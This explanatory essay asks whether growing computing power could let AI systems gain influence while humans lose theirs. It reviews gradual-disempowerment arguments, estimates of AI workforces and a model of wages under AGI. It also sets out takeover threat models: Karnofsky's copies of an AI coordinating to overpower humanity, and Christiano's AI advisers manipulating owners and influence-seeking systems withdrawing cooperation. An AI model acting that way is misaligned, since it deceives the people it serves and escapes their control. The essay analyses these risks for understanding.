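# Whether AI Systems Could Gain World-Shaping Influence as Computing Power Grows, and How Humans Could Lose Theirs

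## What it means for AI to gain influence and for humans to lose it

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means that people lose the ability to run their own lives or shape their society because AI systems have taken over the work and decisions that gave them that ability. One version is a takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. Another is gradual disempowerment, which requires no seizure of power. People lose influence as AI replaces humans in many small steps, each of which makes sense to whoever decides on it. Computing power limits how many AI systems can run at once and how much work they can take on, so its growth matters for both versions.

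### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, has had an AI manager since the spring of 2026. Andon Labs, a safety start-up, rented the space for three years and put a system named Luna in charge. It gave Luna a corporate card, internet access, a $100,000 budget and a single instruction to set up a shop there that made money. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna then designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff.

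In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it recommended the dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab formally employs all the staff and could have refused.

Luna has gained some influence, since suppliers who want shelf space need its approval. The clearest loser is the human manager whom Andon Labs would otherwise have paid to make these choices. Andon Labs has given up fairly little. Its software seems to have less control than co-founder Lukas Petersson suggested when he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the company's shops and cafés have no human "decision-makers". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026)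 quotes a reporter who complained that Luna still needs people to rubber-stamp its decisions, and a clerk who felt he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

Skyfall AI, a second San Francisco company, has gone further in one respect by buying existing businesses and handing them to a network of AI agents called Steve-001. The network runs three small digital businesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one has more than doubled its monthly revenue, one earns slightly less than when it was bought, and the third is too new to assess. When two of the agents got stuck passing the same task back and forth, the network changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

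If this owner gets busy, she might go from approving every purchase to approving only the large ones, then only the annual budget, and later sell the firm to an investment fund that AI agents also manage. Each step can affect whether a person could still change the outcome and how hard that would be, even though no one takes anything from her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a risk analysis from October 2026, makes a similar distinction. It points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules, so dependence on AI need not produce disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. By that standard, no one has been permanently disempowered at Andon Market or Skyfall.

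### Compute, agents and influence

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, measured in arithmetic operations or numbers of chips. Training produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on a very large body of examples. Inference means running the finished model to do work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, usually a model connected to tools such as email, a browser or a bank card.

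Luna is an agent in this sense, and it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that Anthropic trained once. Each phone call Luna answers and each order it places requires inference, which uses chips and which Andon Labs has to pay for. According to the report that Slashdot quotes, by September the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A thousand more Lunas would need more chips but no more training, whereas a thousand more human managers would each need years of schooling.

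From here on, influence means the ability to affect what happens in society, whether or not anyone intends to use it. Philosophers usually start from the narrower idea of power, and *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Power-to is the capacity to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money is the standard example because it helps with almost any goal. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. Luna has a little power-to through its corporate card and a little power-over because it sets the clerks' tasks. AI empowerment means that AI systems gain either kind.

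Power-over does not always harm the people subject to it. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players, yet it would be odd to call them disempowered. Bales calls the largest possible loss disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer has a say over the direction of civilisation, though daily life could remain pleasant for everyone.

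An AI system can gain influence without wanting anything. In one incident, two automated pricing programs on a bookselling site reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million, though neither program had any wishes about the price. A hiring filter likewise affects who gets work without having any wishes. Whether advanced AI systems will have goals of their own matters a great deal for takeover, because a takeover requires a system that tries to seize control. It matters much less for influence, which a system gains as soon as people act on its outputs.

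### Who gains when people lose

If ordinary people lose influence, AI systems might gain it, in the sense that events follow whatever the systems pursue and no human can redirect them. Influence might instead go to the few humans who own or command the systems. Bales mentions a group that uses AI to seize power from everyone else, but an owner who no longer needs employees would also gain influence. Or nobody might gain it, because AI systems could spread into so many parts of life that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or steer. Outcomes would then result from competition between firms and states, as a traffic jam results from the choices of drivers who all dislike it.

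People who worry about AI and power often talk past one another because a remedy for one case may do nothing for another. Taxing the owners of AI companies addresses the concentration of wealth, but it does not help if the owners have lost track of what their companies do. Making each AI system obey its owner helps prevent disobedience but may well strengthen a small ruling group. Who is likely to gain influence may also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly against autonomous agents, in which case other people would gain influence first.

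### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

The fullest statement of the gradual version comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared in January 2025. A shorter version followed that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The argument has six claims, here in paraphrase:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
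2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
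5. The systems affect one another, so a fault in one can worsen the others. Wealth buys policy, for instance, and policy creates wealth.
6. If enough of them drift in this way, humans will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

In the first claim, Kulveit and colleagues hold only that today's institutions satisfy human preferences to some degree, not that they are just. The first two claims describe the present and the past, so historians and economists can check them. The other four are conditional predictions, which the paper supports with reasoning about incentives and with historical parallels. The argument depends mostly on the third claim, because the later ones would be much weaker if laws and elections kept working well in a society that hardly needed human labour.

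### Explicit steering and implicit alignment

The second claim rests on a distinction between explicit steering and implicit alignment. Explicit steering is what people do deliberately to direct an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing which firm to buy from. Implicit alignment occurs when an institution serves people because it needs their work, taxes or consent, whether or not anyone intends it to.

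Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate how people benefit from being needed. A person in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, keep up a long supply chain. They do so because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because employers need their labour. Similarly, a ruler who depends on citizens for taxes and soldiers has reasons to keep them healthy and educated, whatever the ruler thinks of them. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

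Much explicit steering gets its strength from implicit steering. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works only if participants have enough income for the loss of their spending to hurt the company. Automation could therefore leave the rights to strike and boycott legally intact while removing most of their effect.

Voting is the hard case, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, considers the objection that AI-run companies, which it calls "A-corps", would accumulate resources until AI controls much of the economy. It replies in part that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but doubt they would decide much once politicians rely on AI systems to draft the laws and even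 to tell them what the law is, and once the state no longer needs its voters for anything else. The disagreement is about whether formal rights can last once the state stops depending on the people who hold them, which no country has fully tested.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People can lose influence while they get richer. Suppose an economy has a total income of 100, all of which goes to humans. Some decades later, human income has doubled to 200, but total income has grown to 20,000, so the human share has fallen from 100% to 1%. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay well off in absolute terms but lose their share of influence.

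The share matters most for things that both people and AI-run firms want and whose supply is hard to increase, such as land or a government's attention. For buying a haircut or a novel, people are better off with 200 than with 100, whatever their share.

Absolute disempowerment means that people lose the means to meet basic needs, which could also happen in the same example. Suppose food, housing and heating cost 40 out of the original 100. If AI-run firms then bid up the price of land and energy until those necessities cost 250, people with an income of 200 cannot afford them, even though the economy is 200 times its former size. Kulveit and colleagues describe another way this could happen, in which businesses stop supplying some human necessities because serving machines is more profitable.

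The example leaves open who receives the other 19,800. At present, every dollar of a company's profit belongs, at least on paper, to a person or to an institution that people control. If humans own the AI firms and can spend what the firms earn, the human share is far above 1%, and the problem becomes inequality among people. The 1% figure applies if the money instead goes to firms that reinvest everything and are accountable to no one, or to AI systems that in effect own themselves. An intermediate case may be more likely than either, in which people hold the shares but AI systems make all the decisions about how to use the money.

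### Where the idea came from

Philosophers had worried for some time that competition might slowly wear away what humans value. Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an economic version of this worry, in which a firm that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. Each step increases profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the firm, and its customers become other automated companies. In the simplest case, a company that makes mining robots out of steel trades with a company that uses robots to mine steel, and the two could grow for ever without serving anybody.

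Alexander himself raised the main objection, which is that the first companies have to sell to humans and the first investors have to be humans, so people ought to remain the "stockholders of last resort". On this view, a closed loop could form only by accident or because someone rich wanted one. He also did not expect such an economy, since he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory first.

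Three years later, in *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) gave a reason why ownership might not be enough. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and much less good at pursuing what people actually care about. In one of his examples, investors have wealth on paper but lack effective control over resources. They still "own" shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. The post also describes a more abrupt ending, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating.

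The 2025 paper extended the argument from the economy to culture and the state, and made implicit alignment central to it. This partly answers Alexander's objection, because even if humans remain the last shareholders, they may lose the leverage that came from being needed. Critics have since challenged the mechanisms behind the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups the paper with other scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence, and examines whether their proposed mechanisms hold up.

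### The steps from chips to lost influence

Growing computing power would lead to humans losing influence only if several other changes followed. The extra chips would have to run AI workers that can do what people now do. Income would have to shift from wages to whoever controls the computing power. Firms and households would have to hand over decisions, and perhaps ownership as well. Governments that can get their revenue and security from machines would have to become less attentive to their citizens. AI systems may also shape what people believe and choose, which would weaken people's remaining deliberate control. All of this would also have to become very hard to reverse, since a society that disliked the result could otherwise take its decisions back.

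These steps need not happen in order. AI persuasion could change politics while wages stay the same, and a state could automate its police long before its economy. The first and last steps matter most, because the others can't get far without a large and capable AI workforce or become permanent without some form of lock-in. Even if every step holds, it is unclear whether humans must lose influence when an AI system gains it, and whether a sudden seizure of power would come before the slow process finished.

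## How growing computing power becomes a larger AI workforce

A company can add AI workers much faster than a country can add human ones. Once a model is trained, running more copies takes only more chips, as with the shop manager Luna, and factories are making chips in growing numbers. The company can also reduce the computing each task needs, so that its existing chips do more work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and AI progress, points out that nobody can double the human population in a year, whereas OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, roughly doubled its spending on compute between mid-2024 and mid-2025, from $6 billion to $13 billion. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, the workforce and the economy could both grow many times faster than they do now. How close the world is to that depends on how many AI workers the available chips can run and how much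 of a person's job each one can do.

### Running copies of a trained model

Holden Karnofsky set out the argument about copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. The argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky imagined an AI system that could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer, and supposed it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ per second to run. With the computing used for training, the system's makers could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. They could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

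That would be 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and could research how to fit more copies onto each chip.

Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity if enough of them worked together to do so. The arithmetic is the same whatever the copies are used for, so it matters for the gradual path as well as for takeover.

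The inputs were guesses, which Karnofsky adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and known training runs have been much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less than Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰. If running the AI took as much computing as he assumed, that amount would provide about 160,000 years of work. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace it would take nearly five years to get from Grok 4 to 10³⁰ operations.

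### Counting OpenAI's digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many people it would take to match the work OpenAI's hardware could process in a day, on tasks that GPT-5 could already do. It measured the work in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, which are usually a little shorter than a word.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI's models produce a day. The first started from the hardware. Press reports suggested OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Together, these could carry out about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the hardware could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

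The second approach started from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and software that connects to the model directly might add a quarter, for a total of 20 trillion a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of about 19 trillion. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day in July 2025, so the figure is at least plausible.

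The number of tokens in a day of human work is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. However, a GPT-5 token may achieve less than a token's worth of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on software tasks and measures how long the same tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, so eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

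| Measure of a day's human work | Computing needed | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 tokens | about 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million tokens | about 2.4 million |
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ operations per second | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the estimates from the token methods and got a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but only about 0.2% of the world's workers. It is also far more than the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies, and that difference would matter a great deal if OpenAI put most of its digital workers on AI research.

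The last row of the table uses an older method that divides a company's computing power by a guess at the brain's computing power. Epoch AI says the result is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is only 70. Part of this gap arises because the older method assumes a brain working 24 hours a day, while the token methods assume an eight-hour day. Using eight hours for both would reduce the gap to about 20-fold.

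Most of the rest comes from how little computing GPT-5 uses. It needs at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations to produce 240,000 tokens. A brain that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform almost 3 × 10¹⁹ in a working day, about 200 times as many. The brain-based count is a guess about a future system that needs as much computing as a person does. The token count is a better guide to the present, but it covers only tasks the model can do, and it changes with the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

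### How many agents the chips of 2027 could run

A year later Epoch AI produced an estimate for the whole industry, which Li and Bye (2026) summarise in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. The estimate starts from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip, because a shortage of it limits how many chips the industry can make. Epoch AI projected how much of this memory suppliers would ship from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips it could equip, and multiplied that by the number of agents one chip can run at once. An agent here means one session of a model that runs without a break.

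Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at any one time, all using the most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent would supply the hours of about 4.2 employees. Together the agents would supply the hours of about 140 to 720 million full-time workers. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Roughly 3.6 billion people have jobs worldwide, so the agents' hours would equal roughly 4 to 20% of the world's workforce.

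The number of AI agents depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper Chinese model. Running nonstop, the DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees, which is roughly the world's population.

All of these figures are upper limits, based on every chip running agents. Companies also need chips for training and experiments, and slow data-centre construction could delay the use of some chips. In the 2025 estimate, only about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to inference. When Li and Bye calculate possible revenue, they assume that only 20% of the computing does work that customers pay for. Applying that share to the headline figure would leave the equivalent of roughly 30 to 140 million full-time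 workers.

It is unclear whether there is enough work for even that many agents. At current prices, they would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues have recently grown fivefold a year, and if that continues, they will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless revenue grows even faster or prices fall a long way, many of the agents would have nothing to do. Some demand clearly exists. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

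### How fast capacity is growing and prices are falling

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate it doubles every nine months, which is slower than during the surge of 2023.

The capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that it rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, though Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Chips running a model often have to wait for data from memory or other chips, so a new chip that moves data faster can run more agents even if it does arithmetic no faster. The index that Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* therefore rates chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

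Prices have changed even faster. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Stewart notes that this is four times as fast as the fall in cost for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as for lithium batteries. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, on benchmarks that included software engineering.

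A programmer might take an hour to fix a bug and earn $50 to $100 for it. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that having GPT-5 do the same task would cost $1 to $10. A 13-fold fall would cut that to between 8 and 77 cents. At such prices, companies would have a strong reason to use AI for any task it can do reliably. The effect on wages would depend on what else people could still be paid to do.

Better chips are part of the reason that prices fall, so multiplying the 13-fold fall in prices by the 4.6-fold rise in capacity would count some of the same progress twice. Users also do not necessarily pay less when the price of fixed performance falls, because many move to better models or hand over longer tasks. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Quartz (2026) reports that Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that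 coding agents use 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary chat and reasoning about code. A 1,000-fold increase in tokens would cancel out almost three years of price falls at the 13-fold rate.

### How much of a job an agent can finish

Counts of digital workers cover only the tasks that AI can do, so we also need to measure how much real work that is. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in 2025 scored 2.5%. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

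This is a very fast rise, but at 41.3% the model still falls short on more than half of the projects. If a client can't tell in advance which ones, someone has to check them all, and human time does not get 13 times cheaper each year. A hundred million agents with this success rate would therefore be worth less than 41 million reliable ones.

AI models have done less well in tests on complete office tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as a colleague's work would be graded. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard that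 Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Hong and colleagues give some reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful AI systems are at work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Employees also have to gather context that isn't in their written instructions. This need for context may explain part of the difference from the Remote Labor Index, since a freelance project usually comes with a written brief and ends when the client receives the finished files.

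### Work that is hard to divide

A call centre with twice as many agents can answer twice as many calls, but extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can split the problem into different pieces and fit the results back together. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams who produce the same blueprint add no more to knowledge than one team would.

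Most economic models of automated research leave out this limit and assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell considers how quickly a robot factory's productivity could be doubled. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

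AI research has similar bottlenecks. Many experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips lets more experiments run at once but doesn't make each one faster. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which is especially hard for copies of the same model because they tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

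On the other hand, AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than humans in some ways. New copies start with everything the model knows, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI takes over research from people. What happens after that depends on how quickly the tools for coordinating agents improve:

- If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, technological progress can accelerate explosively, as the usual models predict.
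- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Hardly anyone has studied which case is real. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined research problem and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

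Such limits are a bigger problem for Karnofsky's scenario than for gradual disempowerment. The AI copies in his scenario need to do research quickly to multiply. But much of the work through which AI could gain influence gradually, such as assessing loan applications or answering letters to a government office, consists of separate cases that agents can handle at the same time.

### Memory and power

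The supply of chips also limits growth. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value, and a similar share of the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. These companies therefore can't get much more by outbidding other buyers. Further growth requires new factories or chips that do more with the same memory.

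Digital workers also need electricity. The data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, the hardware OpenAI used for inference in 2025 would have needed around 750 megawatts. Divided among 7 million digital workers, that is a little over 100 watts each, similar to what a human body uses at rest.

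At the same ratio, the 140 to 720 million full-time equivalents for 2027 would need about 15 to 80 gigawatts, or between 14 and 70 data centres the size of New Carlisle. This calculation is very crude, and newer chips should need less power for the same work. Still, it suggests that reaching the upper end of the range would require an enormous amount of construction, which makes delays more likely.

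### What counts as one AI worker

AI agents are much harder to count than the people in an office. One agent may start several others to help with a task, then shut them down an hour later. The total also depends on whether one counts sessions, tokens or hours of human work replaced. If agents come to sign contracts or cause harm, courts will have similar difficulty deciding which agent was involved.

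A count of copies also leaves out how fast each one works. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed 2025 scenario, estimates that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of its best model at 50 times human speed. Together, they would do as many hours of thinking as 50 million people. A single copy at that speed might also finish a year of one person's work in about a week, which 50 people working together can't always do.

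Governments are not well placed to settle the matter. MIT Media Lab researchers point out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring what AI agents can do or how they affect the economy. For now, the best figures are estimated from chips and memory, which shows how many agents could run but not how many are running or what they are doing.

### Who the workforce works for

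Even with an accurate count, we would not know how much influence the agents have. Karnofsky's copies were dangerous because he assumed they coordinated against humanity. Today's agents mostly carry out tasks for the companies and customers who pay for the computing, which is concentrated in a few places and companies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's total in 2025.

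A company with ten million capable agents would have something like a very large, unpaid staff that never goes on strike. That would give its owners a great deal of power-to, in Bales's sense. The agents would gain influence only to the extent that the owners let them make decisions or lost track of what the agents were deciding.

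## How income could move from human work to computing power

Most people live mainly on what they earn from work. Economists call the part of a country's income that is paid for work the labour share. If AI agents do more of the work, this share could fall, and more of the income would go to whoever owns the chips.

A shift of income from human work to computing power would matter even if nobody became poorer. Wages give people money they can withhold in a boycott, and they can bargain by striking because their work is needed. If a government replaced every lost wage with an equal payment, people would still lose that bargaining power.

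### An economy in which chips can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if compute could do everything people do. He is an economist at Yale University and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His model has two main assumptions. The first is that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person. The second is that total compute keeps growing without limit.

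In the model, the quantity X of any kind of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute that firms devote to this work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work. It may still be very large, in which case firms could automate the work but would have no reason to. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines need.

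Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If the economy doesn't get more of it, either growth stops or the value of this work rises without limit. He suggests food and energy production, logistics, science and national security as examples. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without this work becoming extremely expensive. Crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

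The first result is that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose humans produced all the energy and AI did everything else. As the number of chips grew, the AI part of the economy would expand while energy production stayed the same. Energy would become so valuable that firms would use compute to produce it too.

This is compatible with comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. People might hope to specialise in whatever AI is relatively worst at, but the principle doesn't require the larger partner to give up any kind of work. If two countries trade two goods and one country is enormous, it produces both goods and its costs set the prices.

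Once compute does some of every bottleneck task, workers and chips can replace each other at a fixed rate. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute.

For example, suppose an economy has 100 workers, 3 units of compute can replace each worker, and each unit produces $10 of output an hour. No employer will pay a worker more than $30 an hour, since 3 units would do the same work for that price. In a competitive market, workers won't earn less than that, because hiring one frees 3 units for use elsewhere. If the economy has 700 units of compute, it produces $10,000 an hour and the workers together earn $3,000, or 30% of output. If compute then grows to 99,700 units, output rises to $1 million an hour, but the workers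 still earn $3,000, or 0.3%.

Workers in the second economy also have much less bargaining power. If half the workers in the first economy went on strike, output would fall by 15%. In the second, it would fall by 0.15%, a loss hardly anyone would notice, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

The limit on wages also applies to supplementary work. Some of it may remain entirely human, but only because people do it for less than the compute would cost. If novelists or waiters cost more than that, firms would automate their work too.

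### Why total wages might not fall

In this model, labour's share of income tends to zero, but workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Restrepo argues that some of them could set up a zone without AGI, where they would produce as before and earn their old wages. If the market uses people efficiently, their work must be worth at least as much outside the zone, because otherwise moving them into it would raise total output.

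The rapid fall in the price of AI need not reduce what workers can buy, even though the cost of compute limits wages. If the compute needed for all kinds of work falls tenfold at the same time, each unit of compute produces ten times as much. Goods become cheaper too, so the equation for wages gives the same answer in terms of what workers can buy. A fall in the compute needed for a single skill can still lower the wages for that skill, so the people who lose are those whose skills become cheap to replace faster than other people's do.

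In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, which makes both chips and people more productive, so wages keep rising along with technology. Labour's share of income still tends to zero because the amount of compute grows and the number of workers doesn't. Workers would therefore be disempowered in relative but not absolute terms.

The guarantee covers only the sum of all wages, so some workers may gain while many others lose. It also depends on human skill and compute being the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid AI firms for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument about wages fails in this case. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, since people own the land as well. But that total could rise even while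 tenants' wages fell and their rents went up.

How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If chips are the limit, firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and workers move gradually to other tasks. If algorithms are the limit, a firm may already have the chips it needs and automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Wages for a skill can then drop suddenly, especially when the last task that uses it is automated.

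Both limits seem to apply now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests a shortage of chips. But the best model still fails on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and more chips alone may not fix that.

### When compute could match human work

The model also gives an upper limit on the labour share:

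labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Restrepo uses a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for the human brain. At the low end, replacing 3.5 billion workers would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations per second.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which equals about two human workers at the low estimate. The running chips could therefore perform about 3.2 × 10²² operations per second. That is about 30 times the figure for the whole economy that Restrepo took from a 2023 estimate, but human work still amounts to about 110 times more computing power than the running chips, even at the low estimate.

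If the stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it will close this 110-fold gap in ln(110)/ln(2.6) = 4.9 years, around the end of 2030. The labour share could then be at most 50%. The table shows the limit for both ends of Restrepo's range.

| Years after the end of 2025 | Highest labour share if a worker equals 10¹⁵ operations per second | Highest labour share if a worker equals 10¹⁸ operations per second |
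|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 48% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 5% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 89% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 6% |

The limit applies only once AI can do every kind of work, including physical work that requires robots, so none of this is a forecast. Until then, people can earn far more than the cost of the compute that would replace them, because nothing can replace them yet. The table shows how quickly the limit would fall once it applied. In the first column, it drops from 48% to 5% in three years, much faster than most governments reform tax or pension systems.

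The date of parity depends heavily on how much computing power is assumed to match one worker. Raising that figure from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second delays parity by about seven years. Basing it on actual tasks would bring parity forward, since Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million digital workers on 480,000 H100s implies about 15 workers per chip, rather than two. At that rate, parity would take less than three years from the end of 2025, but only for tasks that GPT-5 could do.

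Two other simplifications have opposite effects. The calculation ignores that chips can run all week without a break, which makes human work look about four times too large. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that chips' performance in practice can differ from their specifications. If chips deliver about a quarter of their stated speed, the two errors cancel out.

The growth rate is perhaps the weakest assumption. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and has been growing by about 70% annually. Spending can't keep growing that fast for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. If chip sales instead grow 2.5-fold in both 2026 and 2027, spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, parity would come in about 2034.

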